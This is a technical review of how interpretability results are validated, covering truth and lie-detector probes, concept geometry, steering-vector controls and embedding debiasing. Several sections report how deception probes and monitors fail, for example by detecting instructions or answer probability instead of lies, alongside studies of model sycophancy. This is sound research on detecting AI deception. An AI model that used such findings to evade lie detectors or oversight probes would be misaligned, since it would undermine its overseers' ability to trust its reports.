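A low reverse score would not be a good reason to reject a truth probe. A language model also has to represent grammar, topic, tone and much else, so truth could matter even if it took up a small part of the variation. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that the test undervalues such features. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the language model is more informative, and so is testing the probe on a different kind of text.

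The random-network explanation is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. Whether a prompt contains answer options depends fairly simply on its words, so a probe could detect this even in an untrained network's activations. But nothing in the wording of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" shows whether it is true. If a probe judges such statements correctly on topics it wasn't trained on, the model must have learned something about those topics, or about how people write about them.

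### The dispute over concept hierarchies

Random controls were also central to a dispute about how language models represent categories. Kiho Park and colleagues studied the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses to score each token as a possible next token. They reported that the vector for a general concept, such as animal, is at right angles to the difference between the vector for a more specific concept and the general one, such as mammal − animal. On this account, the vector for mammal is the vector for animal plus an independent component. They also reported that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in higher dimensions.

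In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not show these patterns. Their lists first appeared in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and included emotions and five nonsense categories, one of which began with toaster, penguin and jelly. The plots looked much the same, as did plots made with random vectors in place of Gemma's learned ones.

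They attribute the near-right angles to two causes. First, random vectors with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, their cosines typically differ from zero by only about 0.02. Second, the method begins by whitening the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction, and this pushes them further towards right angles.

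For the relation between animal and mammal, the word lists matter more than the number of dimensions. Suppose every word has a vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Let P be the average for the N words in the general category, and C the average for some of those words, the specific category. Both P · C and P · P then equal 1/N, so

P · (C − P) = 1/N − 1/N = 0

This holds for any list and any part of it, even if the words are nonsense. (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages in their example, which breaks this relation.) But if the two lists share no words, P · C is zero and the result is −1/N. The pattern therefore appears when the general list contains every word in the specific one, and unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space don't produce it by themselves.

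Park agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and described new ones. The right angle disappeared when they replaced the general concept with a random one, but it remained when they shuffled the vectors among the words, because the general concept's word list still included the specific concept's words. When they estimated the two concepts from separately chosen words, the right angle disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. Park also said that the critics had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. With that vector, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, whereas a right angle would give 0.

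The new shuffle is a good control for the right-angle result, because it keeps the original procedure and removes only the meaning of the words and the overlap between the lists. The simplex plots are still weak evidence, because almost any small set of vectors in a high-dimensional space forms a simplex.

Passing this control doesn't show that the pattern has any effect in a language model. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words close together in a standard hierarchy of English nouns appear near each other in text more often. From this they derived a geometry in which the main directions of variation separate broad groups first, such as animals from plants, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. They found this geometry in both word2vec embeddings and Gemma's vectors. The hierarchy is real, but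 word co-occurrence is enough to produce it, so it need not reflect a special mechanism for reasoning about categories.

### Answer probability instead of correctness

None of the controls so far would reveal that a direction tracks a closely related property the model has learned, rather than the concept itself. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that this is true of many directions named after correctness, safety or social bias. They propose that these directions track the probability the model assigns to each answer.

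A model can write many different texts that reach the same answer, such as different solutions to a maths problem. Yu and colleagues call the set of texts that reach an answer the answer's basin, and the total probability of those texts the answer's mass. If 60 of 100 attempts at a problem give the answer 12, 30 give 14 and 10 give 15, the estimated masses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A capable model usually gives the correct answer the largest mass, so a probe trained to detect correct answers could succeed by detecting probable ones.

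The experiments used four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). For these questions, Yu and colleagues estimated the masses from the probabilities of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options.

**Aligned and conflicting training sets.** One experiment compared two correctness probes, both trained with the correct answer labeled positive. The aligned probe was trained on questions where the correct answer was much more probable than a wrong one, and the conflict probe on questions where the wrong answer was much more probable. If correctness had its own direction, both probes should have found it. The probes were then used to choose answers to the same new questions and compared with a baseline that picked the answer whose tokens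 had the highest average log probability. The aligned probe beat this baseline in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the conflict probe fell below it in all 12.

They also tried maths problems that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, worked through step by step. Each probe chose one of 128 attempts at each of 188 problems. The aligned probe chose a correct attempt for 148 problems and the conflict probe for 133. Conflicting training hurt here too, but the conflict probe still chose correctly for most problems. How impressive that is depends on how many of the attempts were correct, since a random choice would also do well if most of them were.

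**Probes trained only on wrong answers.** Next, Yu and colleagues took 100 questions, removed the correct answers, and trained a probe to tell the most probable wrong answer from the least probable one. The probe never saw a correct answer in training. It still chose the correct answer to most of the new ARC-Challenge questions, where guessing would get 25%:

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers |
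| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 83% |

A probe trained only on probability can choose correct answers, so choosing them is poor evidence for a correctness direction. The gap between the columns doesn't show that the probe has information the model lacks, because the probe's training labels came from the model's choices among listed options, while the baseline scored each answer separately.

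In the last experiment, Yu and colleagues built a steering vector for Gemma 3 4B from questions where the correct answer was already more probable than the wrong one. They subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers and averaged the differences. They then added this vector while the model scored answers to other questions. The correct answer's log probability rose more than the wrong answer's on questions where the correct answer was already more probable, but less where the wrong answer was. The vector seems to have strengthened whichever answer was already more probable, which would make the model more decisive without making it more accurate.

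Vectors built from aligned questions and from conflicting questions also pointed in nearly opposite directions when plotted in two dimensions, even though both were computed as correct minus wrong. Questions with a larger difference in mass gave longer vectors and stronger steering. Making the vectors equally long removed much of the difference in steering strength. A steering vector may therefore be strong because the model was confident about the questions used to build it.

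The probing results hold across several models and datasets, while the steering reversal comes from one small model and two datasets. How much these results undermine truth probes depends on what the probes are meant to detect. If a model gives a wrong answer most of the probability and has no reason to mislead, it presumably believes that answer, in whatever sense models have beliefs, and a probe for its beliefs should choose the wrong answer too. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that the direction marks what is true, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it marks what the model believes. To tell whether a probe detects belief or probability, researchers need cases in which the model is likely to say something it would otherwise reject.

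Probes can also read the probability of an answer before the model gives one. Yu and colleagues trained probes to predict the chance that two attempts at a question would agree, which is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 in the example above. Given two new questions, the probes correctly identified the one with the higher chance of agreement 63% to 78% of the time. A direction found at the end of a question and named "knows the answer" might therefore measure how consistently the model answers, whether or not its answers are right.

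### Earlier trouble with truth probes

Levinstein and Herrmann had raised a similar worry in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). They took probes that separated true statements from false ones and tested them on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes often did little better than chance. In statements without negation, truth correlates with other properties, such as whether the words are commonly associated. Adding "not" reverses a statement's truth value but doesn't change the association between its words, so a probe that relies on that association will fail.

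In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues examined a method that needs no labels. It searches for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, on the theory that a model's knowledge should have this property. They proved that many features unrelated to knowledge also have it. In one experiment, they added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the method often found the direction for the added word instead of the one for whether the review was positive. In another, the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, and the method could learn to predict her opinion.

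Both studies changed either the truth or one rival property while keeping the other fixed, and Yu and colleagues do the same with probability. The failure on negations was partly a problem of training data. Bürger and colleagues found in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that plain and negated statements differ along a second direction, and that a probe trained on both can work on both. This is a good defence of truth probes, but it deals with only one rival property at a time.

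### Lie detectors under role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent tests in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For about 100 questions per character, they collected each model's answers both in character and as an ordinary assistant. This gave 8,916 responses, all written by the models.

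They call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad because it counts role-play as lying, although an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying. They chose it because users see the same false statement either way. They left out questions the model got wrong as an ordinary assistant.

In this first version of the data, every false answer follows an instruction to play a character, and every true one follows an instruction to be helpful. A probe could get a perfect score just by detecting which instruction was given. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made a second version, in which both the true and the false answers follow the instruction to play the character. They tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception, and many failed, especially on the second version.

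To find out what the probes were following, they built three further tests, each of which sets one rival property against the truth:

| Rival property | How the test separates it from truth |
| --- | --- |
| Probability | Earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, because a stated scoring rule rewards them. This makes a wrong answer to the next question more probable. |
| The character's belief | The prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to say so. |
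| Following instructions | The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as (13) and the wrong one as [11]. |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training data, so the likely cause is that truth was correlated with other properties in that data. For example, many researchers create lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe trained on those lies can do just as well by detecting the instruction as by detecting the lie.

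Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answers conflict with the instructions. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than any earlier probe. This is the strongest evidence in defence of lie detectors, because it shows that a linear probe in these models can track the answers the model gives as an ordinary assistant, even when probability, the character's belief and the instructions all favour a different answer. Yu and colleagues' results may mean that answer probability explains many correctness probes, but it doesn't explain this one.

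However, the new probe has had an easier test than the eight older ones, because its designers knew which rival properties to guard against and its training data already contained conflicts between facts and instructions. A fairer test would use properties that nobody had in mind when designing the probe. The data also leave out questions that the model gets wrong, so passing the test can't show whether the probe tracks the truth or the model's own opinion. A lie detector needs to track the model's opinion, but a probe that does so would be useless for catching honest mistakes.

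A single probe may also be the wrong goal. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best general deception probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is too optimistic because they chose those probes after seeing the results, but experiments with synthetic data suggest that knowing the type of deception in advance would allow similar gains. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, so deception probes share the sensitivity to prompts that Noël found for test awareness.

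### Matching the control to the explanation

A control can rule out only the explanation it was designed to test. Even if a probe passes every control below, the model may not use the direction the probe found.

| Rival explanation | Control | What a pass shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probe memorised items that appear in both training and test data | Give each repeated item a random label and train the same probe | The probe can't easily reach its accuracy by memorising those items |
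| Surface features are enough | Train the best surface classifier and report its error range, or rewrite the examples so that the surface features match | The activations contain more than the surface features that the researchers checked |
| Any large network would do | Train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, and test both on a different kind of text | Training made the property easier to read |
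| The geometry comes from overlapping word lists | Shuffle the vectors among the words, and estimate related concepts from separate words | The pattern depends on what the words mean |
| The direction tracks answer probability | Use questions where a wrong answer is more probable, including some where the model would normally give the correct one | The direction doesn't just follow probability, and the two kinds of question show whether it follows the facts or the model's opinion |
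| The direction tracks instructions or a character's belief | Put both answers under the same prompt, and set the rival property against the truth | The direction doesn't just follow that property |

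## Testing whether a steering effect belongs to the named concept

Steering can show that a direction affects what a model writes, which a probe can't. But a changed output doesn't show that the named concept caused the change. The vector might disturb the model in a general way, or it might encode some other difference between the two sides of the contrast set.

### From paired prompts to an intervention

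A steering vector built from n pairs of prompts is the average of n differences. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and token position, the difference for pair i is

d_i = h(positive prompt i) − h(negative prompt i)

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer and the strength, so researchers usually try many combinations. They should choose among them using different questions from the ones they use for their reported results.

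Steering leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged, so if the model always picks its most probable next token, any change in the output must come from the vector. Embedding tests had nothing comparable, because a table of embeddings produces no output of its own.

The experiment shows that the vector caused the change, but not which part of the vector did. Averaging cancels differences that vary randomly from pair to pair but keeps all the consistent ones. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues demonstrated this with ten concepts in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They built some vectors from examples with the usual mix of topics and others from examples with about 90% drawn from one group of topics. The vectors from the skewed examples had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of their squared length. The steering score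 fell from 0.565 with the usual mix to 0.306 with the skewed examples.

### Following the letter instead of the answer

Answer letters are an easily overlooked confound. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector meant to favour "expected" might therefore just favour the letter C. To test this, they kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant.

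With the original letters, the vectors raised the log probability of the intended answer, relative to its alternative, by 4.63 more than random vectors did. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the vectors' effect on the old letters was still 3.00, while their effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. In all five new arrangements, the effect on the old letters was larger than the effect on the meanings. A component with 15.4% of the vectors' squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect, but removing it did not shift the vectors' effect to the intended meaning.

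This does not always happen. On a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, the vectors followed the meaning in all five arrangements. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, three models followed the letters and one followed the meaning. Varying the letters while building the vector should prevent the problem, but the problem won't show up in a study that uses the same letters to build and test the vector.

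Multiple-choice results may also fail to carry over to written answers. When Gao and colleagues reran Panickssery and colleagues' vectors on Llama 2, the refusal vector raised the multiple-choice score but did not make the model refuse more in its written answers. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

### Matching vectors by their side effects

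To tell an effect specific to the named concept from a general disturbance of the model, researchers compare the steering vector with other vectors, usually of the same length. But a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal length may disturb it by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead matches vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated text.

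Luo and colleagues measured this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Going from 50–50 to 71–29 between two possible next tokens, for example, gives a KL divergence of about 0.10. They adjusted the strength of every vector until its KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change.

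That behaviour was sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. They built an anti-sycophancy vector for layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between two answers on 128 questions. The average shift was 4.23, in the units of the model's raw scores for the answers. They compared this with 320 vectors from each of three families:

- Random directions, with every direction in the space equally likely.
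- Main-variation directions, which are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-shuffled vectors, which average the same differences d_i after a coin flip has decided whether to reverse each one.

| Family | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that matched or beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of the cosine with the tested vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
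| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main-variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-shuffled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The average effect exceeds the 95th percentile of all three families, so it would have passed every comparison at the usual threshold of 0.05. But Luo and colleagues had committed in advance to a p-value below 0.01, and by that standard the effect failed the comparison with sign-shuffled vectors.

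They also required the vector to beat the comparison vectors on its worst cases, measured by the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. That effect was −1.5, and the vector failed against all three families. They did not know how sensitive this part of the test was, so the failure is weak evidence that the vector isn't specific. But steering did move at least seven questions a long way in the wrong direction.

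General disruption of the model explains some of the average effect but not all of it. The random directions shifted the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the vector's effect. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it shifted the score by −3.90, and a vector that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects when reversed.

### Why random directions are easy to beat

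Take a random direction in d dimensions and compute its cosine with each of d axes at right angles to one another. The squares of these cosines add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and

standard deviation of the cosine with any fixed direction = 1/√d

The activations of Qwen3-14B have 5,120 dimensions, which gives a typical cosine similarity of 0.014, as in the table. Almost every random direction is therefore unrelated to the steering vector and to any other concept one might name. Beating 320 of them shows that the vector does more than a push in an irrelevant direction, but not whether it does more than vectors for related concepts.

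Luo and colleagues also grouped all 960 comparison vectors by their cosine with the tested vector. Here are some of the groups:

| Average cosine | Vectors | Average effect | Share of the tested vector's effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |

A vector at an angle of more than 70° to the original can have almost three quarters of its effect. The groups mix the three families, so the cosine may not be the only cause. But many quite different vectors produce similar behaviour, so we can't tell from the behaviour which of them should be called "anti-sycophancy".

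Random directions are still a common control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to check a direction for declining to answer. In Qwen3-4B, the random directions had cosines of 0 ± 0.02 with that direction and no systematic effect. This is good evidence that the vector's orientation matters, but a direction for short or cautious answers might have passed the same check.

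*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Llama, the vector had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions had effects of at most 0.085. In Qwen, the vector's effect was 0.544 and a random direction's was 0.175, but three non-random comparison directions had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. Comparing the Qwen vector only with the random direction would have wrongly suggested that its effect was specific to the task.

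Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drift towards English under random vectors. The right baseline is therefore the measured effect of many random directions rather than zero.

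### Why sign-shuffled vectors are hard to beat

Randomly reversing the differences is meant to remove the concept while keeping the rest of the construction the same. But a quarter of the shuffled vectors still had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the original, which a short derivation explains.

Let u be the direction of the original vector, and let w be a shuffled average, with each sign s_i equal to +1 or −1:

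w = (s_1·d_1 + … + s_n·d_n) / n

The cosine between w and u is (w · u) / |w|. On the top, each difference contributes d_i · u with a random sign. Random signs make the average of the sum zero and let the squares add up, so its standard deviation is rms(d_i · u) / √n, where rms is the square root of the average square. On the bottom, the products between different pairs cancel on average, which leaves a length of about rms(|d_i|) / √n. The √n drops out:

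standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(|d_i|)

If the differences all have the same length, A is the root-mean-square cosine between the individual differences and their average. For the anti-sycophancy vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Adding more pairs doesn't shrink A. Luo and colleagues computed A for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, and it correlated at 0.979 with the simulated standard deviations, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

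The more the pairs agree, the harder the test is to pass. If all the differences were identical, A would be 1 and every shuffled vector would point in the same direction as the original or the opposite one. After matching for side effects, about half of the comparison vectors would be the original vector, so nothing could pass. The real average normally stands out because it is longer, since differences with random signs mostly cancel, but the matching removes that difference in length.

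Luo and colleagues stress that the p-value is still valid despite this. If the labels within each pair were arbitrary, the real vector would be another shuffle and would rarely rank near the top. But the failure is weak evidence against the concept, because all four vectors that did better had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the original.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Across seven behaviours in four models, the steering vectors substantially outperformed random vectors of equal length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors matched by KL divergence. This is compatible with SteerCheck, because shuffled vectors point away from the original steering vector about as often as towards it. The steering vector can therefore easily beat their average even if a few of them match it.

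### Vectors that should pass, and users who are right

Luo and colleagues also tried vectors with more obvious effects, to check that some vector could pass the test. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed the whole test, including the worst cases, in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector that makes text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

These controls differ from the main experiment in a way that probably helped them pass. In every block of 16 pairs, exactly eight differences had their signs reversed, which completely cancels the part that all the differences share. The shuffled vectors should therefore resemble the original less than they do when each sign is set by an independent coin flip. The three passes also depend on the assumption that the two prompts in a pair are interchangeable, and none of them holds if that assumption is even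 slightly wrong.

The most informative check in SteerCheck needs no comparison vectors. It tests whether an anti-sycophancy vector makes the model contradict users even when they are right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who is wrong and one with a user who is right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than like honesty.

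The results differed for free-text answers, which three people rated. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, without lowering it when the user was right. In Qwen the rate rose by less than 2 points. The case for calling the vector "anti-sycophancy" therefore depends on the model and on how one measures the outcome.

### A rival vector built the same way

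*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes comparing a steering vector with one for a competing concept. Xu and Sun built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They derived each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. Another language model then scored every steered answer from 0 to 1 on its use of each framework.

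Plain instructions worked well in all three models, raising the requested framework's score and lowering the other's. The two vectors were nearly interchangeable. Even at the stronger setting, their scores differed by at most a few hundredths, and between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word.

The contrast set explains this result. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral one both in asking for an ethical framework and in specifying which one. The request for a framework dominated both vectors. They shared 92–95% of their squared length (a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90), and the shared part resembled the direction for an instruction to apply an unnamed framework.

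The test can be passed, since the same method could separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one at twice the vectors' natural strength. The evidence is limited to 32 situations and to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A second scoring model's Kantian scores agreed only weakly with the first's, but the word-for-word matches don't depend on any scorer.

Comparison with random vectors would not have revealed the problem. During development, three settings improved the target framework's score by more than random vectors did, yet barely favoured it over its rival. Testing a rival explanation also matters more than comparing with random vectors for Yu and colleagues' correctness vector, which seemed to favour whichever answer was already more likely.

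### Answers that move the wrong way

These tests mainly measure average effects, which can hide answers that move the wrong way. If two thirds of the answers move by 0.3 in the intended direction and one third move by 0.3 in the opposite direction, the average is +0.1. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that reliability varied greatly between behaviours and datasets, that some behaviours could not be steered, and that vectors often failed when the prompts changed. Inputs whose answers move the wrong way are now called anti-steerable. In Braun and colleagues' study of 36 behaviours, about a third of the answers moved the wrong way.

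*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds two warning signs of unreliable steering in the activations used to build the vector. Steering is more reliable when the individual differences d_i point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations separate well along the vector. The thesis concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

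The first of these signs is closely related to A. Pairs that agree make steering more reliable, but they also make sign-shuffled vectors more similar to the original. A researcher could therefore make a vector steer more reliably and also make it less likely to pass the comparison with sign-shuffled vectors.

Steering can also damage unrelated abilities. Raj chose the strength of each vector so that it would lower scores by no more than 1 percentage point on any of three general benchmarks. When tested on new questions, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some settings within the limit still harmed performance on tasks outside the three benchmarks.

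### Steering against plain prompting

If a sentence in the prompt changes the behaviour more than a vector does, the vector may have little practical value. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero. A separate task measured how well each method detected the concept in existing text:

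| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

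A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Its features did poorly at both detection and steering. More surprisingly, linear probes were among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Good detection is therefore no evidence that a direction will change the output, especially when word counts alone detect the concepts almost as well.

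Later work has changed parts of this ranking. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to select and label autoencoder features, which steered about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Xenos and colleagues removed the variation that each vector shared with other concepts. This raised the AxBench score in Gemma 2 9B from 0.48 to 0.84, compared with 1.03 for prompting. Their method also beat a short prompt on tests of truthfulness and emotion in that model, although they tuned the steering for each concept and did not tune the prompt.

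Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) present the strongest challenge in *Steer Like the LLM*. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes them equally at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's pattern, and its results compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. So prompting no longer beats every steering method there, but it still beats the simple difference of averages by a wide margin. Small gaps in AxBench scores mean little, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) finds that the judge tends to favour longer answers.

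None of this decides whether a vector is specific, because a vector's strength doesn't determine whether it carries a confound. Prompting is still useful because, as in Xu and Sun's experiment, it shows that the model can produce the behaviour and that the scoring can detect it, so a vector's failure can't be blamed on the measurement alone.

### A minimum report

Imagine a researcher who subtracts a test-awareness vector to see how a model behaves when it doesn't register a test. The report should include at least:

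1. All the prompt pairs, the layer, the token positions and the strength, with the number of settings tried and the data that decided between them.
2. The effects of adding and of subtracting the vector, next to those of random and sign-shuffled vectors with the same KL divergence on unrelated text. Readers need the full range of effects, the cosines with the tested vector, and A.
3. The effects of rival vectors from the same kind of construction, such as one for formal prompts and one for multiple-choice format. If subtracting the formality vector changes the behaviour as much, the result doesn't single out test awareness.
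4. The effect of a plain instruction on the same scale, for example one that describes the exchange as an ordinary conversation.
5. Results in free text, with any answer letters reassigned, and in cases where the concept and its likeliest substitute predict different behaviour.
6. The share of inputs that moved the wrong way.
7. Any losses on unrelated tasks, including tasks that played no part in choosing the strength.

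With only the first two items, the researcher can claim that this direction changes the output more than the comparison vectors do. Until the researcher has tested the rival vectors, the safest name for the direction is a description of the prompts that produced it.

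## Removing a direction and seeing what remains

Researchers can remove a direction from a model's activations, as well as add one, and see what changes. Embedding researchers did this first, to remove gender bias from word vectors. The vectors' bias score fell to zero, but other researchers could still sort the words into the old gender groups. A language model can likewise keep and use information that a probe no longer detects.

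### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as queen. From every other word vector they subtracted its projection on the gender direction, and then rescaled the result to length 1. An invented space with three numbers per word shows the effect. The gender direction is (1, 0, 0):

she = (0.6, 0.8, 0)  he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

nurse = (0.36, 0.48, 0.8)  receptionist = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8)  captain = (−0.36, 0.48, −0.8)

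The projection of nurse onto (1, 0, 0) is 0.36. Subtracting 0.36 × (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0.48, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 0.51, 0.86). The cosine of nurse was 0.60 with she and 0.17 with he, and is now 0.41 with both.

A further step, equalizing, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It gives both words the pair's average vector outside the gender direction and opposite values along it, so "babysit" ends up equally close to each.

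Bolukbasi and colleagues measured direct bias as the average absolute cosine between gender-neutral words and the gender direction, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations. Subtracting each word's component along that direction makes every cosine zero, so the score is zero whatever else the vectors contain. An unbiased embedding would score above zero, because in 300 dimensions a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with any given word.

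Subtracting the gender direction can leave jobs grouped much as they were. In the invented space, the cosine between nurse and receptionist is 0.99 both before and after the subtraction, and the cosine between nurse and captain goes from −0.54 to −0.47. The third number separates these jobs along the same lines as gender did, but the subtraction doesn't change it because she and he have the same value there.

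### Recovering the old gender groups

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for remaining gender bias in the debiased Google News embedding and in GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in one coordinate of each word's vector, which users can then drop.

Both tests used the most biased words, measured by their projection on he − she in the original embedding, and left out words that are gendered by definition. In the first test, a clustering program split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by closeness, without labels. The second test used 2,500 words from each end, with 1,000 of the 5,000 for training a nonlinear classifier and the other 4,000 for testing it. Guessing would get 50% in both tests.

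| Embedding | Clusters match the old groups | Classifier accuracy on new words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google News, original | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Google News, debiased | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| GloVe, ordinary | 100% | 98.7% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.5% |

Each word's neighbours explain much of this. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across professions, the correlation between the original gender score and the number of male-leaning neighbours was 0.75 before debiasing and 0.61 after.

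These tests use words with extreme gender scores, and the 1,000 in the first test are less than 4% of the vocabulary. The female end includes "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male end includes "rookie" and "training camp". A program that could only distinguish sport from clothing and childcare would sort many of them correctly. The results therefore show that the rest of the vector predicts a word's original gender score, but they don't show how much of the remaining information is stereotype. Repeating the procedure with an unrelated direction, such as one for size, would show how unusual the 92.5% result is.

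Gonen and Goldberg point out that a program screening job applications could learn to favour words from one group without using the gender direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the problem and called it indirect bias. In the original embedding, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress were among the five occupations nearest the softball end of a line between football and softball. After debiasing, all three dropped out of the top five, though bookkeeper stayed. Subtracting the gender direction therefore removes some indirect bias, but far from all of it.

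### A theorem in defence of projection

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting the projection is equivalent to training on an unbiased text. This seems to contradict Gonen and Goldberg, but the proof uses a narrow definition of "unbiased". GloVe and word2vec in effect fit a table M, in which the entry for two words reflects how often they occur near each other. A word w is unbiased with respect to a pair x and y, such as woman and man, if M(w, x) = M(w, y).

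The proof is short. If the embedding reproduces the table exactly, M(w, x) is the dot product of w with a second vector for x, which represents x as a neighbour of other words. Under the theorem's assumptions, these second vectors are just the word vectors multiplied by a constant λ. Therefore

M(w, x) − M(w, y) = λ · w · (x − y)

Once w has no component along x − y, the right side is zero and the two entries are equal.

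The theorem has four conditions:

- The embedding method must amount to factorizing a table of this kind.
- The embedding must reproduce the table without error.
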